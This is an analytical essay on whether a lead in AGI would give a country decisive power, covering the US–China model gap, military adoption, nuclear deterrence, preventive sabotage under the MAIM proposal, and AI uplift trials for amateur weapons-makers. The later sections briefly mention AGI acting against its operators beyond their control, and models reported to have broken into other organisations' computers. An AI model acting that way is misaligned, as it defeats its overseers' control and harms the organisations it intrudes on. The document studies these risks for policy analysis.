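In an essay published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, cites assessments that Chinese open models trail the best American ones by three to six months, and an Epoch AI estimate closer to seven. Epoch AI has also estimated that open models in general, whose weights anyone can download, lag the frontier by about four months. A country with enough chips but no leading laboratory could therefore run models about four months behind the frontier, as long as companies keep publishing them.

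These comparisons use only public models, and both countries also have unreleased ones. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China's unreleased models could make the real gap smaller or larger than it looks. The METR assessment found that Anthropic had three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. If Chinese companies release their best models sooner than American companies do, the published gap understates the American lead.

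Followers catch up partly because matching an existing model gets cheaper over time. In an early 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Amodei estimated that the cost of producing a model of a given quality falls by a factor of about four each year. At that rate, a follower one year behind pays a quarter of what the leader paid, and one two years behind pays a sixteenth. Followers can save more through distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers. The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* that Amodei wants measures against unauthorised distillation, tighter controls on chip exports and stronger protection against theft.

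Theft is the quickest way to catch up. In 2024, Aschenbrenner doubted that the United States would keep its lead, because he thought China could easily steal the important algorithms or the weights of a finished model. Stolen weights would immediately give China its own automated researchers. He also expected China to manufacture adequate chips and to build power stations faster than the United States. His claim that the leader would stay ahead therefore amounts to a recommendation to secure the laboratories.

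The companies have made some effort to improve security. Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the weights from theft and improve alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* also describes restricted computing clusters meant to make its designs harder to steal. Reuters reports that the delay helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues. The fixes are reassuring, but the number of issues raises concerns about Anthropic's security before December 2026.

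If China stole the weights of a model that can do AI research, it would still need chips to run it. A country with a tenth of the computing power could run about a tenth as many copies, and would have fewer chips for experiments. If progress is limited mainly by experiments, export controls would protect a lead even after a theft. If it is limited mainly by ideas, one well-placed spy could do a great deal of damage, and Aschenbrenner thinks someone could convey the essential recipe in an hour-long call.

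A leader also has to decide how to use its lead. Anthropic's six-week delay uses up 12% to 23% of a six- to 12-month lead, unless its rivals slow down too. Aschenbrenner suggests that the United States might pause for six months during the most dangerous period to make its AI safe. If its lead were six months, the pause would leave it level with China. He therefore wants a two-year lead, at least twice what Amodei thinks American companies have.

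### Can armed forces use it before rivals adapt?

Horowitz, whose work Mitre cited to senators, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much it costs and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Under the theory, rich countries quickly copy an expensive method that fits their existing habits, but many forces that can afford a method will still fail to adopt it if officers have to change how they train, promote people and plan battles.

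Aircraft carriers are one of his main examples. Britain had the first carriers, but the Royal Navy mainly saw aircraft as scouts for its battleships. The United States and Japan built their fleets and tactics around attacking with aircraft, and overtook Britain. An American laboratory could likewise build AGI first while another country's armed forces make better use of it.

Horowitz's theory can also favour the leader. When a new way of fighting requires difficult reorganisation, rivals can't easily copy it, so the first country to manage the change can stay ahead for years. The United States would gain a lasting lead if its forces reorganised around AGI and China's did not, but the six-month gap between the two countries' models would contribute little to that lead.

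Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, most benefit the country that spreads them most widely, and that spreading them depends on having many ordinary engineers who can put them to work. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States trained far more mechanical engineers and spread machine tools through its factories. Japan led in several kinds of electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread further through American industry.

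The American position is mixed by Ding's standard. The Cipher Brief cites Stanford's AI Index, which ranks the United States 24th for AI adoption, at 28%, against 61% in Singapore. These are civilian figures, and some of the countries ahead are small, rich states that nobody expects to dominate the world. But the same article points out that OpenAI's Pentagon contract gives access to its models only through the cloud, so the armed forces can't build them into weapons or equipment that has to work after an enemy cuts the connection.

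Narayanan and Kapoor explain more generally why AI capability takes time to become power. They argue that inventing a method, building useful products with it, and changing how people work are separate steps, each with its own limits on how fast it can happen. Organisations deliberately adopt new technology slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and armies have unusually good reasons to, since a targeting system that fails in a new way may kill their own troops.

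A country with a short lead in AGI could lose that lead by putting the technology into military use more slowly than its rival. Suppose the United States gets a model six months before China gets an equally good one, but takes three years to put it into regular military use. If the Chinese armed forces need only two years to adopt theirs, they will finish six months before the Americans.

The best reply is that AGI could do much of the adopting itself. An AI equal to a skilled engineer could rewrite old software, plan supply routes and train its users, and thousands of copies could do so at once. Aschenbrenner goes further and expects AI to solve robotics, after which robots would build factories that build more robots. Earlier technologies such as electric motors could not help with their own adoption, so their history is a less reliable guide. But work at mines, test ranges and building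 sites would still limit the pace until the robots existed, and generals would still have to trust the results. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why forecasters treat models as decisive and let manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics "fade into the background".

Wider adoption would not necessarily help the country with the best model. In Mitre's contest between hiders and finders, AI could find a missile launcher under trees by comparing thousands of satellite images. The launcher's owner could use AI to place decoys, send fake radio traffic and move the real launcher when no satellite can see it. If a decoy costs $50,000 and the missile that destroys it costs $1 million (invented figures), the hider may win even if the finder has better AI.

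If a force with a few precise weapons fights one with many cheap weapons, the outcome depends on which kind AI improves more. Better guidance favours the force with a few excellent missiles if each one hits something important. But AI can also steer thousands of cheap drones, too many for a human staff to control, which favours the country with more factories. China dominates the manufacture of small commercial drones, so an American breakthrough in controlling swarms could help China more than the United States once Chinese engineers had copied it.

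The Gulf War is a poor guide to whether AGI would give a country a decisive military advantage. Stephen Biddle, a defence analyst, argued in 1996 that the coalition lost so few troops because it used advanced weapons against badly trained opponents who prepared their positions poorly and posted few sentries. He thought the same weapons would have been far less effective against better-trained troops. The coalition had also spent years learning to use its equipment, bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the 100-hour ground war, and faced an opponent without nuclear weapons.

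The New '90s, the scenario by Pavel and colleagues in which the United States pulls furthest ahead, depends on rivals being slow both to build AGI and to use it. A laboratory has little influence over how fast foreign armed forces adapt.

### Could AI prevent nuclear retaliation?

An army that could win every conventional battle would still have to worry about a rival's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an attack. In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined whether AI could eliminate that capability. They considered whether it could help a country destroy all of a rival's nuclear forces at once, disable the networks that command them, or intercept the missiles. They concluded that deterrence will probably survive (Rodriguez,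 2026, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*).

Submarines are the hardest forces to destroy. Radar does not work through seawater and light travels only a short distance in it, so hunters depend mainly on sound, and the best submarines make very little. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors and analysis to find even these. AI is good at finding faint patterns in noise, but it can only analyze data that sensors have collected, so the attacker would need sensors across huge areas of ocean. It would also have to track every submarine at once, because even one could retaliate heavily. A single American Ohio-class submarine can carry 20 missiles with several warheads on each. China's submarines are fewer and louder than American or Russian ones, so Aschenbrenner's claim is more plausible against China than against Russia.

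Mobile missiles on land are easier to see but harder to hit. A launcher moving at 60 kilometres an hour can travel 30 kilometres during a missile's half-hour flight, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. Roads and terrain shrink that area considerably, but the attacker would still need to watch each launcher continuously and redirect the missile in flight. AI could speed up the analysis, but satellites have to be overhead at the right time, and the launchers can hide in tunnels or among decoys. Aschenbrenner suggests that millions of tiny drones might find and sabotage the launchers. Nobody has built such drones, and the attacker would have to smuggle them close to the best-guarded sites in the country.

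For missile defence, he cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies reported stopping 99% of about 300 missiles and drones. Many of these were slow drones that took hours to arrive. That October, Iran fired about 200 ballistic missiles, and satellite images showed around 30 impacts on a single airbase. Intercontinental missiles are faster still and can release decoys in space, where a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead.

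Ninety-nine per cent is also much less impressive when the missiles carry nuclear warheads. Suppose a country tries to retaliate with 200 warheads, and the attacker stops each one independently with a probability of 99%. It could do this by destroying 90% of them before launch and intercepting 90% of the rest. The chance that none arrives is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, or 13%.

On average, two warheads would get through. If the attacker had a 99.9% chance of stopping each warhead, the chance of stopping all of them would rise to about 82%. The rival could lower that chance again by building more warheads.

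| Warheads | Each stopped 99% of the time | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 13% | 82% | 98% |
| 600 | 0.2% | 55% | 94% |
| 1,700 | Almost zero | 18% | 84% |

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China's whole stockpile held about 600 nuclear warheads in early 2025. Russia has about 1,700 deployed.

All these figures assume that what happens to one warhead tells us nothing about what happens to another. A cyberattack on command links would break that assumption. Imagine an attack with an 80% chance of cutting every link, so that no launch order gets through and no warhead leaves the ground. If it fails, the rival launches all 200 and the attacker's defences stop 90% of them. The average warhead then has a 98% chance of being stopped:

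0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98.

If each of the 200 warheads had an independent 98% chance of failing, there would be a 1.8% chance that none arrived. With the shared failure, that chance is 80%, though about 20 warheads hit their targets in the other 20% of cases. An attacker doesn't need near-perfect results against 200 separate weapons if one success can disable them all. Command links are therefore the best place to look for a disarming capability, and averages from missile tests would not show whether a disarming strike would work.

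Nuclear states have tried for decades to ensure that they could still launch if their leaders were dead or their normal communications were cut. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister telling the captain what to do if the government no longer exists. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if its leaders were dead, and Russia is thought to still have it. The United States can send launch orders from aircraft. In each case, cutting the normal links does not reliably prevent a launch. An attacker would also have to break into systems that differ between countries and are partly old and partly offline, without being able to rehearse.

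New technology may reopen some of these gaps. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* warns that AI is being built further into nuclear command and communications. Software that helps officers process warnings faster also gives an attacker more code to exploit. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large AI lead could make a disarming first strike possible again.

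Pimpale is right that deterrence is not guaranteed to last, but the size of the lead is crucial because rivals will respond. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that they may be able to use the same technologies to restore the balance, although it is not yet clear how. They could also respond without AI, for example by adding warheads, dispersing launchers, or sending more submarines to sea. A country six months behind could do several of these things faster than the leader could build an ocean-wide sensor network.

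A breakthrough in hacking might leave no time to respond, so it deserves more attention than breakthroughs in sensors or interceptors. It is also the hardest to assess in advance, because the published evidence on AI's hacking abilities comes mainly from commercial and civilian networks. Nobody outside the governments concerned knows how well a nuclear command system would withstand an attack.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani warn that AI could make nuclear weapons more dangerous even if countries can still retaliate. According to Rodriguez, they fear arms races, riskier nuclear postures and very short response times. None of these would give the first country with AGI a decisive advantage.

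### Would the leader be able and willing to use its advantage?

The government of the first country with AGI might not control it. Private companies build the leading American models and have their own views about how the armed forces should use them. Anthropic won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025 but refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. According to The Cipher Brief, the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which it had previously done only to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. A president could probably force a company to cooperate in an emergency, but if the company sued, the case would use up much of a six-month lead.

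The first country with AGI might also be unable to control it. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument because assuming a more capable AI makes the military advantage more plausible but control less so. He accepts that controlling superintelligence is an unsolved technical problem, which is one reason he wants time to work on it.

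Leaders talk as though the advantage would be decisive. Trump said "Whoever wins AI, wins", and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said of a Chinese lead that "Nothing else would matter" (both quoted in *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, The New Indian Express). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first. These statements are evidence of what powerful people believe and may act on, but they don't make the belief more likely to be true.

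The closest historical case is the American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. The Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in that period, and the United States did not use its bombs to stop either. Harry Truman had few bombs and did not want another war. Aschenbrenner could reply that superintelligence would give its owner far more than a few dozen bombs, including options that kill fewer people, so a president might be more willing to use it. That is a reasonable argument, since a government that could disable an enemy's air force without killing anyone would surely be tempted to do so.

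He proposes that the United States, once it is clearly winning, offer China a deal rather than attack. China would accept rules on superintelligence in return for a share of the benefits and a promise that nobody will interfere in its affairs. For this to work, China has to believe it has lost. If the advantage is a secret way into Chinese command networks, revealing it would help Chinese officials close it, but keeping it secret would give them no reason to give in. A fleet of new weapons would be easier to demonstrate but would take longer to build.

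A threat also has to be one the leader might carry out. Suppose a president's advisers say they have a 99.9% chance of stopping each of a rival's 200 warheads, independently of the others. There is then an 18% chance that at least one arrives and destroys a city. The advisers have never tried this in a real war, so the president might see only a 70% chance that their figure is right and a 30% chance that the true figure is 99%. That raises the chance of losing at least one city to about 39%.

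## Could the race for AGI bring on a conflict?

If a government expects its country to lose the race to AGI and be permanently weaker as a result, it has a reason to attack before the leader finishes. Strategists call this a preventive attack. As Mitre warned, a government's beliefs about AGI could matter as much as the technology, so war could break out over a lead that would never have been decisive.

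In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before China could test a bomb. President Johnson held back, and China carried out its first test in October 1964. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash, applies the same reasoning to AGI. A state might fight to deny AGI's advantages to a rival or to secure them for itself, so the country in the lead could also be the attacker. The paper finds that the odds of such an attack depend heavily on what leaders believe about AGI. This fits the results of an exercise that Predd and colleagues ran on rival AGI programmes, in which players who expected a lasting advantage for the first country to develop AGI favoured a more aggressive response.

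### When would an attack look worthwhile?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would suffer 10 units of harm from sabotaging a rival's AI project and 100 from permanent inferiority. If the sabotage is certain to work, it looks worthwhile once the rival seems more than 10% likely to build AGI and gain lasting superiority from it, because 10% of 100 is 10.

Suppose the government's advisers see a 30% chance that the rival builds AGI within ten years, and a 20% chance that AGI would then give it lasting superiority. The rival's overall chance of gaining lasting superiority this way is 6%, too low to justify sabotage. Then a respected forecaster publishes a 70% chance of AGI within ten years. If the advisers accept the new figure, the rival's overall chance rises to 14% and sabotage looks worthwhile, although the forecaster wrote nothing about war or the balance of power.

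The answer changes if the sabotage might fail, if the rival might retaliate, or if the rival can make a believable promise.

| Assumption | Sabotage looks worthwhile if the rival's chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| Sabotage always works and has no other consequences | 10% |
| Sabotage works half the time | 20% |
| Sabotage always works but has a 20% chance of starting a war that costs 300 | 70% |
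| Sabotage works half the time and has the same chance of starting that war | Never |
| Sabotage always works, but the rival promises not to exploit its lead and has a 50% chance of keeping its word | 20% |

At 14%, any one of these changes would make the government hold back. The risk of war matters most, because it adds 60 to the operation's expected cost, which would otherwise be 10.

Promises are harder to arrange, since nobody could punish a dominant state for breaking one. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney suggests that the United States could instruct its AI models never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block anyone from building a model without that rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a strict limit. China would also need a way to check that the instruction was in place and worked.

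A government can also wait. If it could learn in a year's time whether the rival was going to succeed, it would need to attack only in the 14% of cases where the danger was real, for an expected loss of 1.4 instead of 10. Waiting is worse only if, when the danger is real, the government has more than about a 68% chance of finding out too late to stop it. A forecast that AGI will lead to superintelligence within weeks is therefore more dangerous than one that AGI will come early but develop gradually.

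In his newsletter, Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concludes from the RAND research that explaining to policymakers how powerful AI might become could make war more likely, but that keeping them uninformed seems crazy. Silence would achieve little anyway while the heads of AI companies publicly predict when AGI will arrive. Forecasters would do more good by giving the chance of AGI and the chance of lasting superiority separately, so that readers don't mistake a new estimate of AGI's arrival date for evidence about who would dominate whom.

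### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the best-known proposal for managing this danger, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They assume that states will threaten one another's AI projects, and they try to make the threats predictable. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang at the time ran Scale AI, which supplies training data.

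"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival could control it, so states will sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance. Because sabotage is fairly easy, the paper predicts that the threat of it will deter such bids. It argues that the AI powers already deter each other in this way, and recommends that governments make the arrangement more stable.

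Their ladder of escalation runs from spying to war:

1. Spies find out what the rival's AI projects are doing.
2. Insiders or hackers covertly spoil training runs, for example by tampering with data.
3. Open cyberattacks hit the cooling systems of data centres or the power stations that supply them.
4. Physical attacks destroy data centres.
5. States threaten or attack targets unrelated to AI.

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without suffering nuclear retaliation. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that nuclear deterrence worked because neither side gained by striking first, whereas MAIM requires states to be ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the comparison was a teaching aid and that MAIM relies on pre-emption,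 like American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

That answer makes MAIM clearer but less reassuring. A president who is unsure whether a nuclear attack is coming can wait, because the submarines will survive, but under MAIM a president who waits may lose the chance to act. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States, China and Russia all have them.

### Would states know when to attack?

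Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, an early RAND commentary on MAIM, warned that a state might attack too soon because it had poor intelligence about its rival's progress. Imagine a 5% chance that a rival is making a bid for dominance. Intelligence analysts detect 90% of real bids, but they also raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no bid. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the bid is real is only

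0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.095) ≈ 32%.

In the simplest version of the earlier example, 32% is more than enough to justify sabotage, so the government would attack and be wrong about two times in three.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, and this is why they want inspections and other ways to verify what a rival is doing. But a false alarm is more dangerous when a government has adopted sabotage as a doctrine, because that government already has the plans and forces ready to act.

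Critics also complain that MAIM has no clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, thinks this could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months or years. They also argue that a vague line can deter, since nobody has used a cyberattack to bring down the American power grid even though Washington has never specified exactly what it would do in return.

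The grid is a poor comparison because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a company can automate its research a little at a time. Delaney points out that a state could keep each step too small to provoke an attack. Even METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign spy would probably have less data to judge from. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that "AGI" itself would be a useless red line.

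Better security at the laboratories would make it harder for rivals to monitor and sabotage their work. Delaney lists leaving some weaknesses in place among the policies that would suit a supporter of MAIM, because rivals could then see what was happening and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. A country that can steal a finished model also has less reason to fear being left behind. The protection Aschenbrenner wants for American models would therefore preserve a lead but remove China's less drastic alternatives to a physical attack. This isn't a good reason to leave the models unprotected, since criminals could steal them too, but advocates of tighter security seldom consider it.

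### Would sabotage work, and would it stay limited?

Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think far less would be needed, because frontier models depend on billions of dollars of equipment in data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily. Their argument is good for a single giant training run, but it weakens as companies spread training and research across many sites or start to build underground, although Delaney thinks this would take a lot of time and money. Data centres are already targets in war. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but both countries are just across the Gulf from Iran, and data centres in Ohio or Inner Mongolia would be much harder to reach.

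Even effective sabotage might not deter anyone. Rehman and colleagues argue that a state that stops its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys, so a determined government might as well keep going and hope to escape. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still force such a government to spend money on protection, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. But to do more than slow a determined rival down, the attacker has to threaten something besides the AI project, which means making the threats at the top of the escalation ladder, where the risk of war is greatest.

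Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. By the same estimates, there is a 17% chance that China carries out the sabotage and the United States refuses to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). This outcome is the most likely to lead to war, though American companies might simply rebuild in safer places instead. These estimates are one researcher's judgements, and he treats the three steps as largely independent.

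### RAND's alternatives

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also recommends that the United States improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, keep up its AI investment, and protect its data centres and the rest of society against attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter new AI-enabled weapons. They see belief in an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage as a main source of danger.

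In the earlier example, resilience makes an attack less attractive by lowering the chance that sabotage works, and a promise does so by making it less harmful to lose the race. But a hardened data centre can look like preparation for a bid for dominance. RAND's researchers would build one to discourage an attack, while Hendrycks and Khoja would treat heavy hardening as a sign of hostile intent.

Which view is right depends on how suddenly AI would change the balance of power. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that neither side faces a single moment of defeat. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled suggests that some of those steps may come quickly, but it gives little reason to expect military power to change suddenly. Preparing to survive an attack therefore looks wiser than preparing to launch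 one.

Rival countries may break promises to develop AGI slowly because they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would prefer that both go slowly, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models the choice as a balance between the perceived benefit of being first and the perceived risk of AGI. Leaders who think AGI might escape everyone's control have less reason to race, even if they don't trust their rival any more.

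### The ambiguous years or the final sprint?

RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, asked several specialists what makes the race dangerous. In the resulting collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps, Brundage and colleagues disagree about whether a faster race would be safer.

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, worries most about the long period before AGI, when governments know that something important may be coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers' uncertainty about each other contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten this period. She thinks governments could use AGI, once it exists, to simulate how a blockade or sanctions would affect a rival, and so make fewer mistakes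 in a crisis.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the danger comes from the speed of AI development itself. Companies already cut corners on safety to get ahead of one another, and he expects the consequences to get worse as armed forces adopt their products. He also warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

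Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because their timelines differ. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long period of uncertainty that could be shortened. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the period of uncertainty is already too short to reduce by much.

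Kreps also assumes that governments can track one another's progress through published test results and how much computing power companies use. A hurried race makes this less likely, because companies and governments have more reason to hide their progress. Anthropic's redaction of METR's evidence is an early example. In a fast and secret race, governments would face both the uncertainty Kreps describes and the haste Brundage describes, with less time to wait for better information.

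James Fearon, a political scientist who also contributed to the collection, expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI, as Winter-Levy and Lalwani do. Karl Mueller of RAND accepts that this may be true but worries about leaders who believe otherwise. He divides the ways of preventing an attack into three types: making it likely to fail, threatening retaliation, and offering reassurance. Threatening retaliation is the least dependable against covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

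### Is China racing for AGI?

Most writing on MAIM assumes that China would attack to stop the United States. That assumption makes sense only if Chinese leaders think that AGI is coming and that it matters who gets it first.

Chinese policy documents offer mixed evidence on whether China is racing to build AGI. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mainly about adoption. Its targets for AI agents and smart devices are more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and it sets no date for AGI.

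Specialists read this evidence differently. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese technology at Georgetown University, argue that China is seriously pursuing AGI by several routes, including robotics and research modelled on the brain. They think observers who look only at language models miss much of this effort. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS study of AGI and the superpowers, finds a "messy and still-developing mix" of motives. He thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports on official thinking, Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

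Some Chinese companies are openly pursuing AGI, including DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said it is the company's goal. The lack of a government deadline is therefore weak evidence that China isn't pursuing AGI, since American companies also began without one. But the government would decide whether to launch a preventive attack, and there is little evidence that Chinese leaders currently fear permanent defeat.

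Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that language models can lead to superintelligence. If an American company built superintelligence, Chinese leaders might have to revise their beliefs with little time to check them.

The United States might also be the attacker. Stokes recommends an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and wants officials to study options including strikes on data centres. William Hartung, an arms analyst, calls such strikes "the height of recklessness". Stokes is planning for a contingency, not predicting a war, but Chinese officials can read his recommendation, and it may make them less likely to believe American promises of restraint.

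### Does AGI make war over Taiwan more likely?

Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so forecasts of AGI affect how people judge the danger to the island. At the September 2025 House hearing, Hammond said a Chinese takeover would cause a "global depression" by cutting off the supply of chips. He also described a future in which Americans build AGI but China uses it in factories and gets the economic growth. He asked for more American chip manufacturing and tighter limits on sales to China.

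Defense One's report of the hearing went further, arguing that if China's government expects AGI within four years, its harassment of Taiwan looks more menacing. Taking over Taiwan might give China a lasting advantage in AI, and its leaders might accept a global depression to get it. The article does not attribute that argument to Hammond.

The inference is weak for several reasons. Its evidence about Chinese expectations is growing support for a 2029 date in state-run media, which is much weaker than evidence of what Xi Jinping believes. China would also struggle to keep the factories running after an invasion, since they depend on foreign machines, materials and software, and on engineers who might flee.

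China could instead aim to deny the chips to everyone. American companies buy far more of them than Chinese companies do, so a halt in production would hurt American AI more. But American data centres would keep the chips they already have, so the halt would stop the United States from adding to its lead without erasing it. An invasion would also cost far more than the covert sabotage in the earlier example, so a government that wanted only to slow American AI would try hacking first.

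In July 2025 the White House let Nvidia sell China its H20 chips, which are useful for AI. Such sales help China catch up, but they also give it more to lose from a war that stops chip production. AGI forecasts may give China an extra motive for a conflict it has older reasons to consider. A conflict could also affect the race for AGI. Delaney thinks Chinese attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if fighting had already begun over Taiwan.

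### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. On 25 September, after another summit, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The two governments were due to hold their next exchange by November.

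An incident channel would help most in the situation RAND's players faced, when an attack has begun and nobody knows whether a government, a terrorist group or an AI is responsible. Beijing could tell Washington that it was suffering the same attack, and offer evidence. The channel would do less to ease the fear of falling permanently behind, which gives a state a reason for preventive attack. To ease that fear, the dialogue would have to produce something like the promise Mazarr proposes, or an agreement that each side could verify.

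Agreements on AI are difficult to verify because military and civilian AI often use the same chips and models. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that inspections strict enough to be useful would expose military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies agree to make military AI recognisable, for example with distinct hardware or watermarks. This might reduce confusion about weapons, but it wouldn't reveal whether a civilian laboratory was close to superintelligence.

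The American and Chinese governments have reached a narrow agreement before. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments have had less success communicating in crises. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

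## Could AGI arm non-experts or escape control?

Two of the dangers on Mitre's list could arise whichever country builds AGI first. An amateur might use AGI to make a weapon that only experts can make now, or an AGI might act against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop (loss of control). Researchers have tested how much AI helps amateurs, and several AI companies have reported that their models broke into other organisations' computers.

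### Knowing how to make a weapon and making one

Written instructions leave out much of what a biologist learns by practice, such as what healthy cells look like, how to avoid contaminating them, and what to do when an experiment fails for no obvious reason. Researchers call this tacit knowledge. Someone planning a biological attack would also have to obtain materials and equip a laboratory without attracting attention.

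Before releasing a model, AI companies have to judge how much it might help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction. In September 2024, OpenAI rated its o1 model a "medium" risk for biological and other weapons of mass destruction, the highest rating at which its policy allowed a release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. It had not established that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, but it could not rule this out.

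A month later, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues began a laboratory trial of Opus 4 and other leading models, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet. Both groups attempted tasks that used a harmless virus and together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged their samples did not know which group had made them.

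Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With only nine successes, chance had a large influence on the result, so it doesn't show that AI made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, between 1.6% and 17% might succeed with it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They estimate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

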